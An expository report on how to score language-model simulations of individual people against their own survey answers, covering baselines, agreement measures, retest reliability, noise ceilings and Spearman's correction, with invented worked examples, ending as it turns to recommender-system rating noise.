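# Ceilings and baselines for scoring how well an AI predicts one person's judgments

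## What does raw agreement with one person's answers tell us?

A simulation of a person is a language model given information about one real individual and told to answer questions as that individual would. Researchers also call it a digital twin, an agent or a surrogate. The information in the prompt is called the persona, and it can be as short as one line giving age, sex and political party. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used personas of about 128,000 characters, drawn from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Social scientists want simulations so they can try out a study before paying human participants. Developers want assistants that could negotiate or work on a user's behalf. Doctors and relatives sometimes have to choose for a patient who can no longer speak, and would like to know what the patient would have chosen. To test a simulation,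 researchers compare its answers with the person's own, and they often report the result as a percentage.

In an invented example, a model simulates one woman, and researchers test it on 100 yes/no questions. She has already answered them, but the researchers left her answers out of the model's prompt, so these are called held-out questions. The model's answers match hers on 72 questions, so the raw agreement, before any comparison or correction, is 72%. When she answers the same questions again some weeks later, she matches her own earlier answers on 80. A rule that uses no information about her and always gives the answer most people give matches 68.

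The model looks poor against a perfect score of 100, since it gets more than one question in four wrong. It looks nearly perfect against her own 80, because it agrees with her nine-tenths as often as she agrees with herself. It looks barely tailored to her against the 68, because all the information the researchers gave the model about her added only four correct answers.

The 80 estimates the ceiling, the highest score a predictor could reach given that the woman's own answers vary. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) notes that people sometimes change their answer when researchers repeat a question, and it is hardly fair to mark a model down for missing an answer the person would not repeat. Her agreement with herself is not quite the same as the ceiling, though many studies treat them as one. The 68 is the floor, the score of a prediction that uses no information about the target person.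 The model's score minus the floor, here four points, is the personalisation gain. Some studies combine the model's score with the ceiling or the floor into a single number, but the three separate numbers are easier to understand at first.

A model can gain four points over the common answer in different ways. On a yes/no question, a prediction that departs from the common answer is right exactly when the common answer is wrong. A model could therefore score 72 by departing from the common answer four times and being right each time, or by departing 20 times and being right on 12 and wrong on eight. The first model rarely makes a prediction specific to the woman but is reliable when it does. The second does so more often, but tossing a coin would do at least as well on those 20 questions about one time in four. Studies pool hundreds or thousands of people partly because 100 questions to one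 woman are too few to show whether a small gain is luck.

The figure also depends on how strictly the researchers held the questions out. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) describes giving the model a respondent's answers to about 175 survey items, leaving out the item under test, and asking how the same respondent would answer it. But a persona can contain the same answer in other words. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built personas from two-hour interviews, so they checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey item with an interview question and dropped 27 survey items that more or less repeated an interview question. When they predicted a personality trait from survey answers, they removed every answer about that trait. They removed less for attitude questions, so a model predicting someone's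 view of sex before marriage could still read that person's view of sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. This is a legitimate test, but it is easier than predicting an opinion from less closely related facts about the person's life.

A good score on held-out responses does not show what a simulation can be used for. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that existing tests mainly establish how well a system predicts held-out responses or reproduces patterns of behaviour, and do not establish how much human data collection a researcher could skip.

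### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is one of four measures that studies of simulated people use, and the same predictions can score well on one measure and badly on another.

The plainest is exact match, the measure behind the 72:

exact match = questions where the prediction equals the answer ÷ all questions

Raw agreement suits questions whose options have no order, such as religious affiliation. It is harsh on rating scales, because if the person answered 7, a prediction of 6 counts as just as wrong as a prediction of 1. Someone who knows nothing about the person scores best by predicting the most common answer (the mode).

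For rating scales, many researchers use a measure that gives credit for near misses:

closeness = 1 − (mean absolute difference between prediction and answer ÷ range of the scale)

Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 while the simulation answers 6. The difference is one step out of a range of six, so the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. On yes/no questions this formula gives the same result as exact match. On longer scales it favours cautious predictions near the middle. A prediction of 4 on the seven-point scale is never more than three steps from the person's answer, so it always scores at least 0.5.

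The other two measures are correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, even if one list is higher overall. Its meaning depends on which numbers go into the lists.

within-person correlation = r(predictions, answers) over all questions, for one person

across-people correlation = r(predictions, answers) over all people, for one question

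The within-person correlation is high when the model correctly predicts which questions draw higher answers. The across-people correlation is high when the model correctly predicts which people give higher answers to a given question. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, call the first a profile correlation and the second an item-level correlation. Many papers just write "correlation", so the reader has to look up which one it is.

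In an invented example, three people rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a simple predictor predicts each statement's average rating for all three people.

| | Enjoys meals with friends | Would pay more for organic food | Plans to buy a luxury watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleo | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Prediction for everyone | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The lazy predictor matches three of the nine answers exactly, where random guessing would match just over one. Its closeness is 0.89. Its within-person correlations are 0.99 for Ana, 0.94 for Ben and 0.87 for Cleo, which would be very high for most of social science. It gets all these scores because nearly everybody likes meals with friends more than luxury watches. Only the across-people correlation shows that the predictor doesn't distinguish between people. It gives all three people the same number in each column, and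 a correlation is undefined when the predictions don't vary. Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

Real data show a similar pattern. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) computed the within-person correlation for 1,567 participants. The language model, given a full persona for each participant, averaged 0.350, while the average answer of the other participants, which uses no persona, averaged 0.415. Zhang and Ma tested several models on 17 tasks and found overall accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, with medium to large profile correlations. The item-level correlations on those tasks were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than a random baseline could produce. The accuracy and profile correlations alone would have made the models look much better.

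A high correlation within one person also doesn't guarantee a low error. Park and colleagues predicted five personality traits for each participant from little more than age, gender, race and politics. The correlation was 0.73, but the average error was 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as predicting the sample's average for everybody.

The across-people correlation suits many research purposes because, as Peng and colleagues observe, social scientists often want to know who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product. But it ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation given only the demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. Given the full persona, it might predict 3 and 5, which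 puts the two people in the right order but still misses each by one point. On one real outcome in the study, the fuller persona raised the across-people correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised closeness only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Which of these matters depends on the use. A researcher sorting people into more and less anxious can use predictions that are all one point too high. A patient's doctors need to know whether she would want a treatment, and knowing only that she would want it more than another patient would doesn't help them much. The across-people correlation measures how well a model separates the members of a sample on one question. It isn't defined for a single patient, and it can be high even when the model is wrong about her.

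Matching a population is a weaker test than any of the four. Suppose a set of simulations reproduces the share of people who support a policy, and even the full spread of opinion. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling the predictions, so that each goes to the wrong person, would not change the averages or the spread. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) concludes that recovering population patterns well should not count as validating a simulation of any particular person.

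### Chance level

Chance level is the average score from random guessing. It is 50% on yes/no questions and 20% on questions with five options, so the same raw agreement means different things on different questionnaires. Saying that a model predicts someone "far better than chance" is therefore more informative than giving a bare percentage, but it is still too easy a claim to make.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because it treats every option as equally likely, and people's answers aren't spread evenly. If nine people in ten say yes to a question, a coin flip matches about five of the ten and a constant "yes" matches nine. A coin flip uses no information about the woman or about people in general, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about people in general. A model that beats the coin may therefore be showing only that it can predict how most people answer.

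Park and colleagues used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing matched 35% of participants' answers, and giving the sample's most common answer to each question matched 59.3%. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. Giving the most common answer therefore covers more than half the distance between chance and people's own consistency, without using any information about the individual. Simulations built from demographics alone matched 60.4%, which is 25 points above chance but about one point above the most common answer.

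Closeness scores also start high, even for random answers. In the study by Peng and colleagues, answers drawn at random from the scale scored 0.629. The language model scored 0.734 with an empty persona, which made the prompt the same for every participant, and 0.748 with the full persona. The full simulation therefore scored 0.119 above chance, but only 0.014 of that gain came from the 500 answers each participant supplied.

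The choice of comparison matters just as much when a model returns a probability for each option instead of a single answer. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) recommends scoring the probabilities against each person's own answers with a proper scoring rule, a formula on which a forecaster does best by reporting the probabilities it actually holds. It then recommends comparing the result with two forecasts that are the same for everyone: the frequencies with which other respondents chose each option, and the model's own average forecast. A model that beats chance but scores worse than its own average forecast would have done better by giving that average for everyone.

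## How consistent are people with their own earlier answers?

Researchers measure how consistent people are with a retest, in which they ask them the same questions twice and count the answers that match. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the retest as the standard way to measure what Klaus Krippendorff, a theorist of content analysis, called stability, which is one person's agreement with themselves over time. Krippendorff distinguished stability from reproducibility, which is agreement between people, and from accuracy, which is agreement with a given standard. Stable answers can be inaccurate, for example when someone misreads a question the same way both times.

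### Running a retest

Ideally, the same people answer the same questions in both rounds, with the same wording, answer options and kind of form, so that only the date changes. If some participants read a news story before answering the first time, they should read it again the second time. Otherwise, the retest can't separate their own inconsistency from the effect of the story.

Some participants drop out before a retest. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had people label short texts twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 who began the first task, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks. People who return are probably more conscientious, so a retest may reflect the more consistent members of the sample. A ceiling for a simulation should therefore come from the same people and questions as the model's score.

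The interval between asking a question and repeating it is harder to choose. If it is short, people remember their answers and repeat them, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics, which lists more than 80,000 papers, and found only 56 that reported how well annotators (people paid to label texts) agreed with themselves. The interval was impossible to work out in 15 of these, and most of the others repeated the questions within the same session. The review also describes two experiments that varied the interval: Li and colleagues compared one week, two weeks and a month, while Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared gaps from a few minutes to a few days. In both, people became less consistent as the gap grew. Fading memory or real changes of mind could explain this.

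In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked people to label the same texts for hate speech again after two to eight weeks. They saw no further decline in self-agreement after the second week, though they had few data points. They switched the language of half the texts, between English and German, and people agreed with themselves slightly more often on those (76.9%) than on texts in the same language (72.3%). Remembering the exact words therefore doesn't seem to have raised the scores, although 22 participants are too few to be sure.

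A long interval has the opposite fault of counting real changes as noise. In the General Social Survey's panels, the same Americans answer a core set of questions up to three times, two years apart. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, used the panels from 2006 to 2014 to estimate each question's reliability, the share of the variance in answers across people that is stable rather than noise. Unemployment status and hours worked had lower estimated reliability than most other questions about work, probably because the recession of 2007–2009 changed people's jobs and their answers correctly changed too.

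The first interview can change how people answer the second. A question about a policy may prompt someone to read about it or to form a view for the first time. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) compared records from 2006, 2008 and 2010 and found convincing evidence that earlier participation changes answers to at least some questions.

Two weeks is a common compromise, but the best interval for a ceiling depends on what the model has to predict. If the persona and the target answers date from the same week, a two-year retest would set the ceiling too low, because it would include two years of change that the model doesn't have to predict. If the model is given last year's interview and must predict this year's answers, a retest after a year is fairer, because real change is part of what makes the task difficult.

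### Converse and Achen on unstable answers

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what unstable answers mean. Philip Converse studied a panel of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found low correlations between the same person's attitudes in different years. In 1964 he concluded that many citizens "do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that had long divided politicians (quoted in Zaller and Feldman, 1992). On this view, many respondents have no attitude to report and make up an answer because an interviewer has asked for one. Converse called such answers "nonattitudes".

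Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that most people have steady opinions but answer inconsistently because survey questions and response categories are vague. He modeled each answer as the person's attitude plus error caused by this vagueness. When he estimated the error and applied the estimate to the main earlier study, it explained nearly all of the inconsistency.

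The two views can produce the same retest figure and still imply different ceilings. Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no question twice, and 80 give the same answer both times. If Converse is right, perhaps 60 of them have a firm opinion and repeat it, while the other 40 answer as if tossing a coin and match themselves half the time, which makes 60 + 20 = 80. If Achen is right, perhaps all 100 have a firm opinion, but each answer has an 11.3% chance of missing it. The two answers then match when both hit or both miss:

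0.887² + 0.113² = 0.80

If Converse is right, a model with complete information about these people would match about 80 of their recorded answers. A more detailed persona would not improve its predictions for the 40 coin-tossers, because they answer at random. If Achen is right, a model given everyone's real opinion would match about 89, and clearer questions would raise that figure.

A retest with only two rounds can't decide between real change and random fluctuation, as Zaller and Feldman point out. Three rounds can, given some assumptions. Random noise lowers the correlation between any two rounds by the same amount, however far apart they are. Lasting changes of mind accumulate, so they lower the correlation between the first and third rounds most. If the noise is equally large in each round and independent between rounds, and if attitudes drift without tending to return to where they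 were, then

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.60, the formula gives a reliability of 0.60 and no lasting change. If the first and third rounds correlate at only 0.48 while the other two figures stay at 0.60, reliability is 0.75 and real change accounts for the rest of the instability.

According to Zaller and Feldman, panels with three and five rounds strongly suggest that almost all instability in survey answers is random. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 attitude and behaviour items from the General Social Survey panels. The pattern was complex, but it was more consistent with people having settled dispositions than with people continually updating their views. For many attitudes, then, even a two-year retest may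 reflect less real change than one would fear.

That evidence doesn't settle the argument between Converse and Achen, because answers would fluctuate at random whether people lacked opinions or the questions were vague. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to compare people who follow politics closely with people who don't. If many people lack real attitudes, those who pay little attention to politics should give the least stable answers, whereas vague questions should make everyone's answers less stable. Some studies find almost no difference between politically sophisticated and unsophisticated respondents, and others find differences that are often small.

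*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports a retest after ten days that gives some support to Achen's view. The correlation between rounds was 0.75 for independents, 0.68 for people who leaned towards a party, 0.66 for weak partisans and 0.65 for strong ones. If anything, people with weaker party ties gave more stable answers. But strength of partisanship is only a stand-in for interest in politics, which the survey didn't measure.

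A single question about party identification can be as stable over time as a scale built from 25 items. If poor questions caused all the instability in people's answers, the single question should be less stable than the scale. It seems more likely that people hold some attitudes more firmly than others.

A third account, between the other two, is that people hold several considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone might think of her taxes in one interview and of her mother's hospital bills in the next. A model could predict which side she takes more often, but not which consideration will come to mind in a given interview.

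### Retest figures

Across the 293 General Social Survey items that Hout and Hastings examined, people generally answered questions about demographic and religious facts more consistently than subjective questions. Sixty-two items had a reliability above 0.85, another 71 fell between 0.70 and 0.85, and the rest, more than half, fell below 0.70. Hout and Hastings nonetheless judge that most of the 293 items scored well. Fifteen items fell below 0.40, and most of those concerned racial stereotypes or discrimination by race or sex. Even with a very good model, it would be hard to predict who will give which answer to questions like these.

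The ten-day retest that Bang and colleagues report used 14 questions on topics such as climate policy, banking rules and taxes, each with a seven-point scale. An earlier study had recruited the participants through an online marketplace for paid tasks. They moved from one side of the midpoint to the other in only 8.1% of cases, but they often changed how strongly they agreed or disagreed, and their retest correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. Consistency was lower in older political surveys, where typically only about half of the public gave the same answer in two interviews a few months apart.

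Personality questionnaires do better, with retest correlations for the main traits usually around 0.8 over a few weeks. A large part of the advantage is arithmetic. A personality score averages the answers to several questions, and the noise in the separate answers partly cancels out. If each question has reliability r and the noise is independent between questions, the average of k questions has

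reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Four questions with a reliability of 0.50 each make a scale with a reliability of 0.80. The ceiling is therefore higher for predicting trait scores than for predicting the single answers that make up those scores, even when the people and questions are the same.

Choices between gambles are less stable than one might expect. In these experiments people choose between, say, a sure £40 and a coin toss for £100, and the same pair comes round again later. They commonly reverse something like a fifth to a third of their choices, often within a single session. The experimenter states the amounts and the odds exactly, so vague wording of the kind Achen described can't be the main reason. A better explanation is that people are close to indifferent about many of the pairs. If someone picks the sure money with probability p each time, independently,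 her two choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Retest agreement is 82% when p is 0.9, but 58% when p is 0.7. An experimenter can therefore raise agreement by choosing pairs of options that are further apart in value, or lower it by choosing options that are closer together, without any change in the people.

Consistency varies most among annotators. The highest figure comes from *Correction as Annotation* (2026), in which one expert in Latin marked the grammar of medieval documents. When the same phrases recurred weeks or months apart, the expert's labels matched at least 99% of the time. The paper treats this figure as an upper bound, since it is easiest to be consistent when the text is formulaic. Judgments about meaning or tone are much less stable, as the two studies led by Abercrombie show.

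| What people judged | Who and how many | Interval | Retest agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar of medieval Latin (*Correction as Annotation*) | 1 expert | Weeks or months | 99.3% to 100% | not given |
| Hateful or not (Abercrombie and colleagues) | 22 paid annotators, 96 texts | 2 to 8 weeks | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Offensive or not (Abercrombie and colleagues) | 16 paid annotators, 50 texts | 2 weeks | 74.4% | 0.27 |
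| Positive, negative or objective (same study) | the same 16, 50 texts | 2 weeks | 69.2% | 0.17 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (same study) | the same 16, 50 texts | 2 weeks | 72.6% | 0.28 |
| Whether a phrase refers to something (same study) | the same 16, 50 texts | 2 weeks | 80.5% | 0.22 |

Kappa measures agreement and corrects for chance. The last four rows probably understate ordinary consistency, because the researchers picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Even so, people's answers were not clearly steadier on the bottom two tasks, which linguists tend to think of as objective, than on the two above them.

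People can also differ widely in consistency, which an average doesn't show. In the hate speech study, the least consistent annotator matched 20% of their earlier labels and the most consistent matched 91.6%. Random clicking between two options would match about 50%, so 20% suggests something systematic, such as a different idea of what counts as hateful the second time. In the four-task study, everyone fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 texts per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about three points, so those 16 people may have been almost equally consistent. A single ceiling for everyone would therefore suit the people in the four-task study far better than those in the hate speech study.

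A person can be more consistent on one part of a task than on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. Months later the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. A model predicting this expert's answers would have a high ceiling for the divisions and a lower one for the labels.

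Sometimes the first round is a poor guide because people are still learning the task. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores. Perhaps they had come to use the scale in the same way. The choice of texts may matter too, since the first scores had been far apart on many of them. Extreme disagreements are partly due to chance, so they tend to shrink when the texts are scored again.

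### How the measure changes the figure

How consistent a person appears depends heavily on the number of answer options and the measure used. Suppose a man retakes a survey with a seven-point scale, repeating half of his answers exactly and moving one step on the other half. His exact agreement is 50%. His closeness, which gives credit for near misses, is 1 − 0.5 × 1/6, or 0.92. If the researchers count only whether he stayed on the same side of the midpoint, he may also score above 90%. A ceiling therefore has to use the same measure and the same grouping of answers as the score it limits.

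A retest correlation, like the across-people correlation for predictions, misses a shift that affects everyone. It also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. If the stable differences between people have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. In a more uniform group, where the stable variance is 1, the same noise gives 0.50. Students at one university can therefore look less reliable than the general public just because they differ less from each other.

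Lopsided questions, on which nearly everyone gives the same answer, cause the most confusion. Kappa was designed for this problem. It measures how far agreement exceeds what people would reach by chance if each round kept its share of yes and no answers but the two rounds were unrelated:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The next table compares two invented questions, each of which 100 people answer twice.

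| | Lopsided question | Balanced question |
|---|---|---|
| Yes both times | 89 | 45 |
| No both times | 1 | 45 |
| Yes, then no | 5 | 5 |
| No, then yes | 5 | 5 |
| Retest agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Retest correlation | 0.11 | 0.80 |

On the lopsided question, 94 people say yes in each round. If the two rounds were unrelated, their answers would still match 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of the time, so the observed 90% is barely higher than chance. Only one of the six people who said no the first time said no again. We therefore learn almost nothing about a person from a no on this question, and a model can't learn to predict who will say it. On the balanced question, the same 90% reflects lasting differences between people.

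Predicting yes for everybody would match 94% of the answers to the lopsided question, more than the 90% of answers that match people's own earlier ones. Retest agreement is therefore not always the highest possible score.

The hate speech study had 74.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.49, while the four-task study averaged 74.2% and 0.23. The kappas differ so much because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Working back from those averages, chance agreement would be about 50% in the first study and roughly 66% in the second. A low kappa doesn't prove that people are answering badly. When almost everybody gives the same answer, there are few lasting differences to detect, and a few slips can obscure them.

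Careless respondents can raise or lower measured consistency. Suppose attentive people repeat 85% of their answers on balanced yes/no questions, and one person in ten clicks at random. The random clickers match their own earlier answers half the time, so overall agreement falls to 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5%. With five options, they would match only 20% of the time and lower overall agreement more. Someone who always clicks the first option without reading raises overall agreement, because their answers match perfectly as long as the options stay in the same order.

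Careless answers can even produce a retest correlation on a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. Suppose 90 of 100 people sincerely answer yes both times, and the other ten click yes or no at random. On average, five people answer no in each round, and 95% of people give the same answer twice. The retest correlation is 0.47, even though none of the no answers is sincere, because they all come from the same ten people. The correlation reflects a lasting difference in whether people read the question.

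Researchers often add attention checks, questions with one obviously correct answer, and drop the people who fail. In the hate speech study, 28 people finished both rounds and six missed at least one check. Abercrombie and colleagues excluded those six, but agreement was similar when they included them. So random clicking was probably not the main cause of the inconsistency, though these checks may miss people whose attention drifts. If researchers drop careless people from the retest, they should also drop them from the model's score. Otherwise the model is scored on random clicks, while the ceiling comes only from people who were paying attention.

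## Is a person's own consistency the highest score a model can reach?

No, a model can in principle predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do. An earlier answer may have been a slip, and a model that always predicts the person's most likely answer avoids that source of error. We can still use retest agreement to help estimate how high a model can score, but the limit is usually higher than the retest figure.

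### Answers chosen from a list

Suppose that whenever a woman answers a certain yes/no question, she says yes with probability 0.8 and no with probability 0.2, and that one answer doesn't influence the next. If researchers ask her twice, her answers match when both are yes or both are no:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A model that has these probabilities should predict yes every time, and it will be right 80% of the time. Her earlier answer predicts her next one less accurately because it is a no one time in five, and a no matches her next answer only 20% of the time.

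Many studies report normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's retest agreement. This score can exceed 1, and here a perfect predictor would score 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or 1.18.

The same reasoning works for any number of options. If the person gives the options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

retest agreement = p₁² + p₂² + …

best possible accuracy = the largest of p₁, p₂, …

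| Probability of each answer | Retest agreement | Best possible accuracy | Best ÷ retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% | 90% | 1.10 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 68% | 80% | 1.18 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 58% | 70% | 1.21 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.6, and 0.1 for each of four others | 40% | 60% | 1.50 |

On yes/no questions, the ratio in the last column never exceeds about 1.21. It can be higher with more options, because a person's slips then scatter over several answers and rarely match.

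Researchers don't know these probabilities, but they can still work out a range from the retest. Call the largest probability m. None of the probabilities is larger than m, so each square is at most m times the probability itself. The probabilities add up to 1, so the squares add up to at most m. They also add up to at least m², since m² is one of them. Retest agreement therefore lies between m² and m, which means that m lies between the retest agreement and its square root. The range also holds for averages over many questions, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average:

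average retest agreement ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ √(average retest agreement)

If a person's retest agreement is 80%, the best possible accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 80% to about 89%. If all the questions are yes/no, the top of the range is slightly lower, at 88.7%.

The best possible accuracy is 80% if the woman is completely certain on 60 questions and answers the other 40 by coin toss. It is 88.7% if she leans equally strongly on every question. Converse would expect the first pattern and Achen the second, if their ideas are applied to the questions one person answers.

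The woman in the report's opening example repeated 80 of her 100 answers when retested, and the model matched 72. The model's score is 90% of the ceiling if the ceiling is 80, but 81% if it is 88.7. Treating retest agreement as the ceiling can therefore make a model look closer to perfect than it is.

A third round of questions doesn't show which pattern is right, because we would expect three identical answers on 70 of the 100 questions under either one. A fourth round helps if researchers predict each fourth answer from the majority of the first three. That prediction would be right 80% of the time for the woman who is either certain or torn, and 86% for the woman who leans equally strongly on every question.

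### Numerical answers

For ratings and other numbers, we can treat each answer as a stable value plus noise that averages zero. If, as in the earlier example, the stable values have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, the retest correlation equals the reliability, 0.80. The best predictor is the stable value itself. It correlates with the answers more strongly than an earlier answer does, because only one of the two lists contains noise:

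highest possible correlation = √reliability = √0.80 = 0.89

A retest has twice the squared error of the best predictor, which predicts the person's stable value. The difference between two answers from the same person contains the noise of both, so its average square is 1 + 1 = 2. The difference between an answer and the stable value contains the noise of one answer, so its average square is 1. This ratio holds however the noise is spread over people and questions, so a retest gives an exact limit on squared error but only a range for the limit on raw agreement.

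In this example, predicting the item mean for everyone gives a squared error of 5, compared with 2 for using each person's earlier answer. But if the stable variance were 1 and the noise variance 2, the item mean would have an error of 3 and the earlier answer an error of 4. Whenever reliability is below 0.5, other people's average answer predicts a person's next answer with less squared error than the person's own last answer does. More than a dozen of the General Social Survey items that Hout and Hastings examined had an estimated reliability below 0.40.

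The best prediction depends on how researchers score it. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) points out that the average of a person's possible answers gives the smallest squared error, but the median gives the smallest absolute error. Closeness, which gives credit for near misses, uses absolute error. If the noise follows a bell curve, a retest has about 1.41 times the absolute error of the best predictor, so a model could reach a closeness of about 0.94 when retest closeness is 0.92.

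Neuroscientists face the same problem when they test how well a model predicts recordings of brain activity, which vary even when the same person sees the same picture again. They call the limit this puts on a model's score a noise ceiling. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) describe work by van Bree and colleagues on the common mistake of treating the reliability of the recordings as the highest correlation a model could reach. Reliability limits the share of variance a model can explain, which is the square of the correlation.

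Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.72 with answers whose reliability is 0.80. The limit on the correlation is 0.89, so the model has reached 81% of it. Dividing 0.72 by 0.80 would wrongly give 90%. Measured by variance, the model explains 0.72² = 0.52 of a possible 0.80, or 65%. The 81% and 65% figures are both correct, but they measure different things, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

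Even when the questions are repeated more often, the estimated ceiling can be too low. One method correlates each round of answers with the average of the other rounds, but that average still contains some noise, which lowers the correlation. If single answers have a reliability of 0.64, the true limit is 0.80, but correlating one round with the average of four others gives only 0.75. Maier and colleagues found that the existing methods they examined underestimate the noise ceiling, each in different settings.

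### Spearman's correction for attenuation

The square root in these limits comes from a formula that the English psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. He wanted to know how strongly two qualities were related when he could measure both only with error. Noise weakens, or attenuates, a correlation, and his formula estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

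Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.50 with people's answers, and the answers have a reliability of 0.64. To correct for noise in the answers alone, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of that reliability, which gives 0.50 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.63. This estimates how well the predictions correlate with people's stable opinions.

A language model's predictions can also vary when researchers rerun the same prompt. If the predictions have a reliability of 0.81, correcting for noise in both the predictions and the person's answers gives 0.50 ÷ (0.80 × 0.90) = 0.69. This is roughly the result researchers could expect if they averaged a very large number of runs and compared them with noise-free answers. It overstates the performance of a model that will be run once per question, because the model's inconsistency is a real fault that users will notice. Researchers who intend to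 average many runs can do so and report the result instead of estimating it.

Corrected correlations can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. A small retest might put the reliability of the answers at 0.30 when it is really 0.40. An observed correlation of 0.60 then becomes 1.10 instead of 0.95. These chance errors matter most when reliability is low, because the formula then divides by a small number. Capping the result at 1 makes it look acceptable but doesn't remove the error.

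A value above 1 can also mean that the predictions and answers share some noise. Suppose someone misreads the word "oppose" throughout a questionnaire, and the model sees some of these answers in the persona. It can predict other answers affected by the same misreading. If the person reads the questions properly a month later, the misreading counts as noise in the retest, even though the model could predict it. The observed correlation can then be higher than the retest ceiling.

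Even a sound correction doesn't improve the predictions. Someone deciding whether to rely on a simulation for a particular person will still get predictions with the uncorrected error.

### When the assumptions fail

All these limits assume that the answers in the two rounds are independent draws, that people don't remember their earlier answers, and that their underlying opinions don't change between rounds. Real retests break these assumptions to some degree, which makes some limits too high and others too low.

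If people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, the ceiling comes out too high. Take a question on which everyone says yes with probability 0.8, and suppose half of the people repeat their first answer from memory. Retest agreement rises from 68% to 84%, but a perfect predictor still gets only 80% right. This breaks the rule that the best possible accuracy is at least as high as the retest agreement, and a perfect model would have a normalised accuracy of only 0.95.

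Real changes of opinion, by contrast, make the estimated limit too low. Suppose everyone answers a question with complete certainty, but one person in ten changes their mind before the second round. Retest agreement is 90%, which suggests a limit between 90% and 95%. Yet a model with a good enough persona from the first week could get 100% of that week's answers right. Bang and colleagues likewise note that their ten-day retest gives a lower bound on reliability because it includes real changes of opinion.

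Answers given on the same day can share a cause, such as a bad mood, that is gone by the retest. If half of the noise variance of 1 comes from a mood that affects every answer that day, the squared error between the original answers and a retest weeks later is still 2, which suggests that no model can get below 1. But a model that detects the mood from other answers given that day could get down to 0.5. The improvement would be real, but it would come from predicting how the person felt that day. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the persona on one day and the target answers on another.

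Mistakes that a person repeats on the retest don't lower their consistency score, and a model can learn to predict them. The limits apply to predicting what people will answer, which isn't always what they believe.

A model may also fall well short of even a low ceiling. The best predictor in these calculations knows each person's probabilities exactly, while a real model has to infer them from a noisy persona.

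### Film ratings and the magic barrier

Researchers who build recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, ran into this limit long before anyone simulated people with language models. They usually score predictions of how many stars a customer will give a film by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) noted that many new algorithms had an average absolute error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale, about the same as well-tuned older ones. It suggested that the field might be reaching a "magic barrier" set by the natural variability of people's ratings. In support, it cited *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995), an early study in which people rated films a second time.

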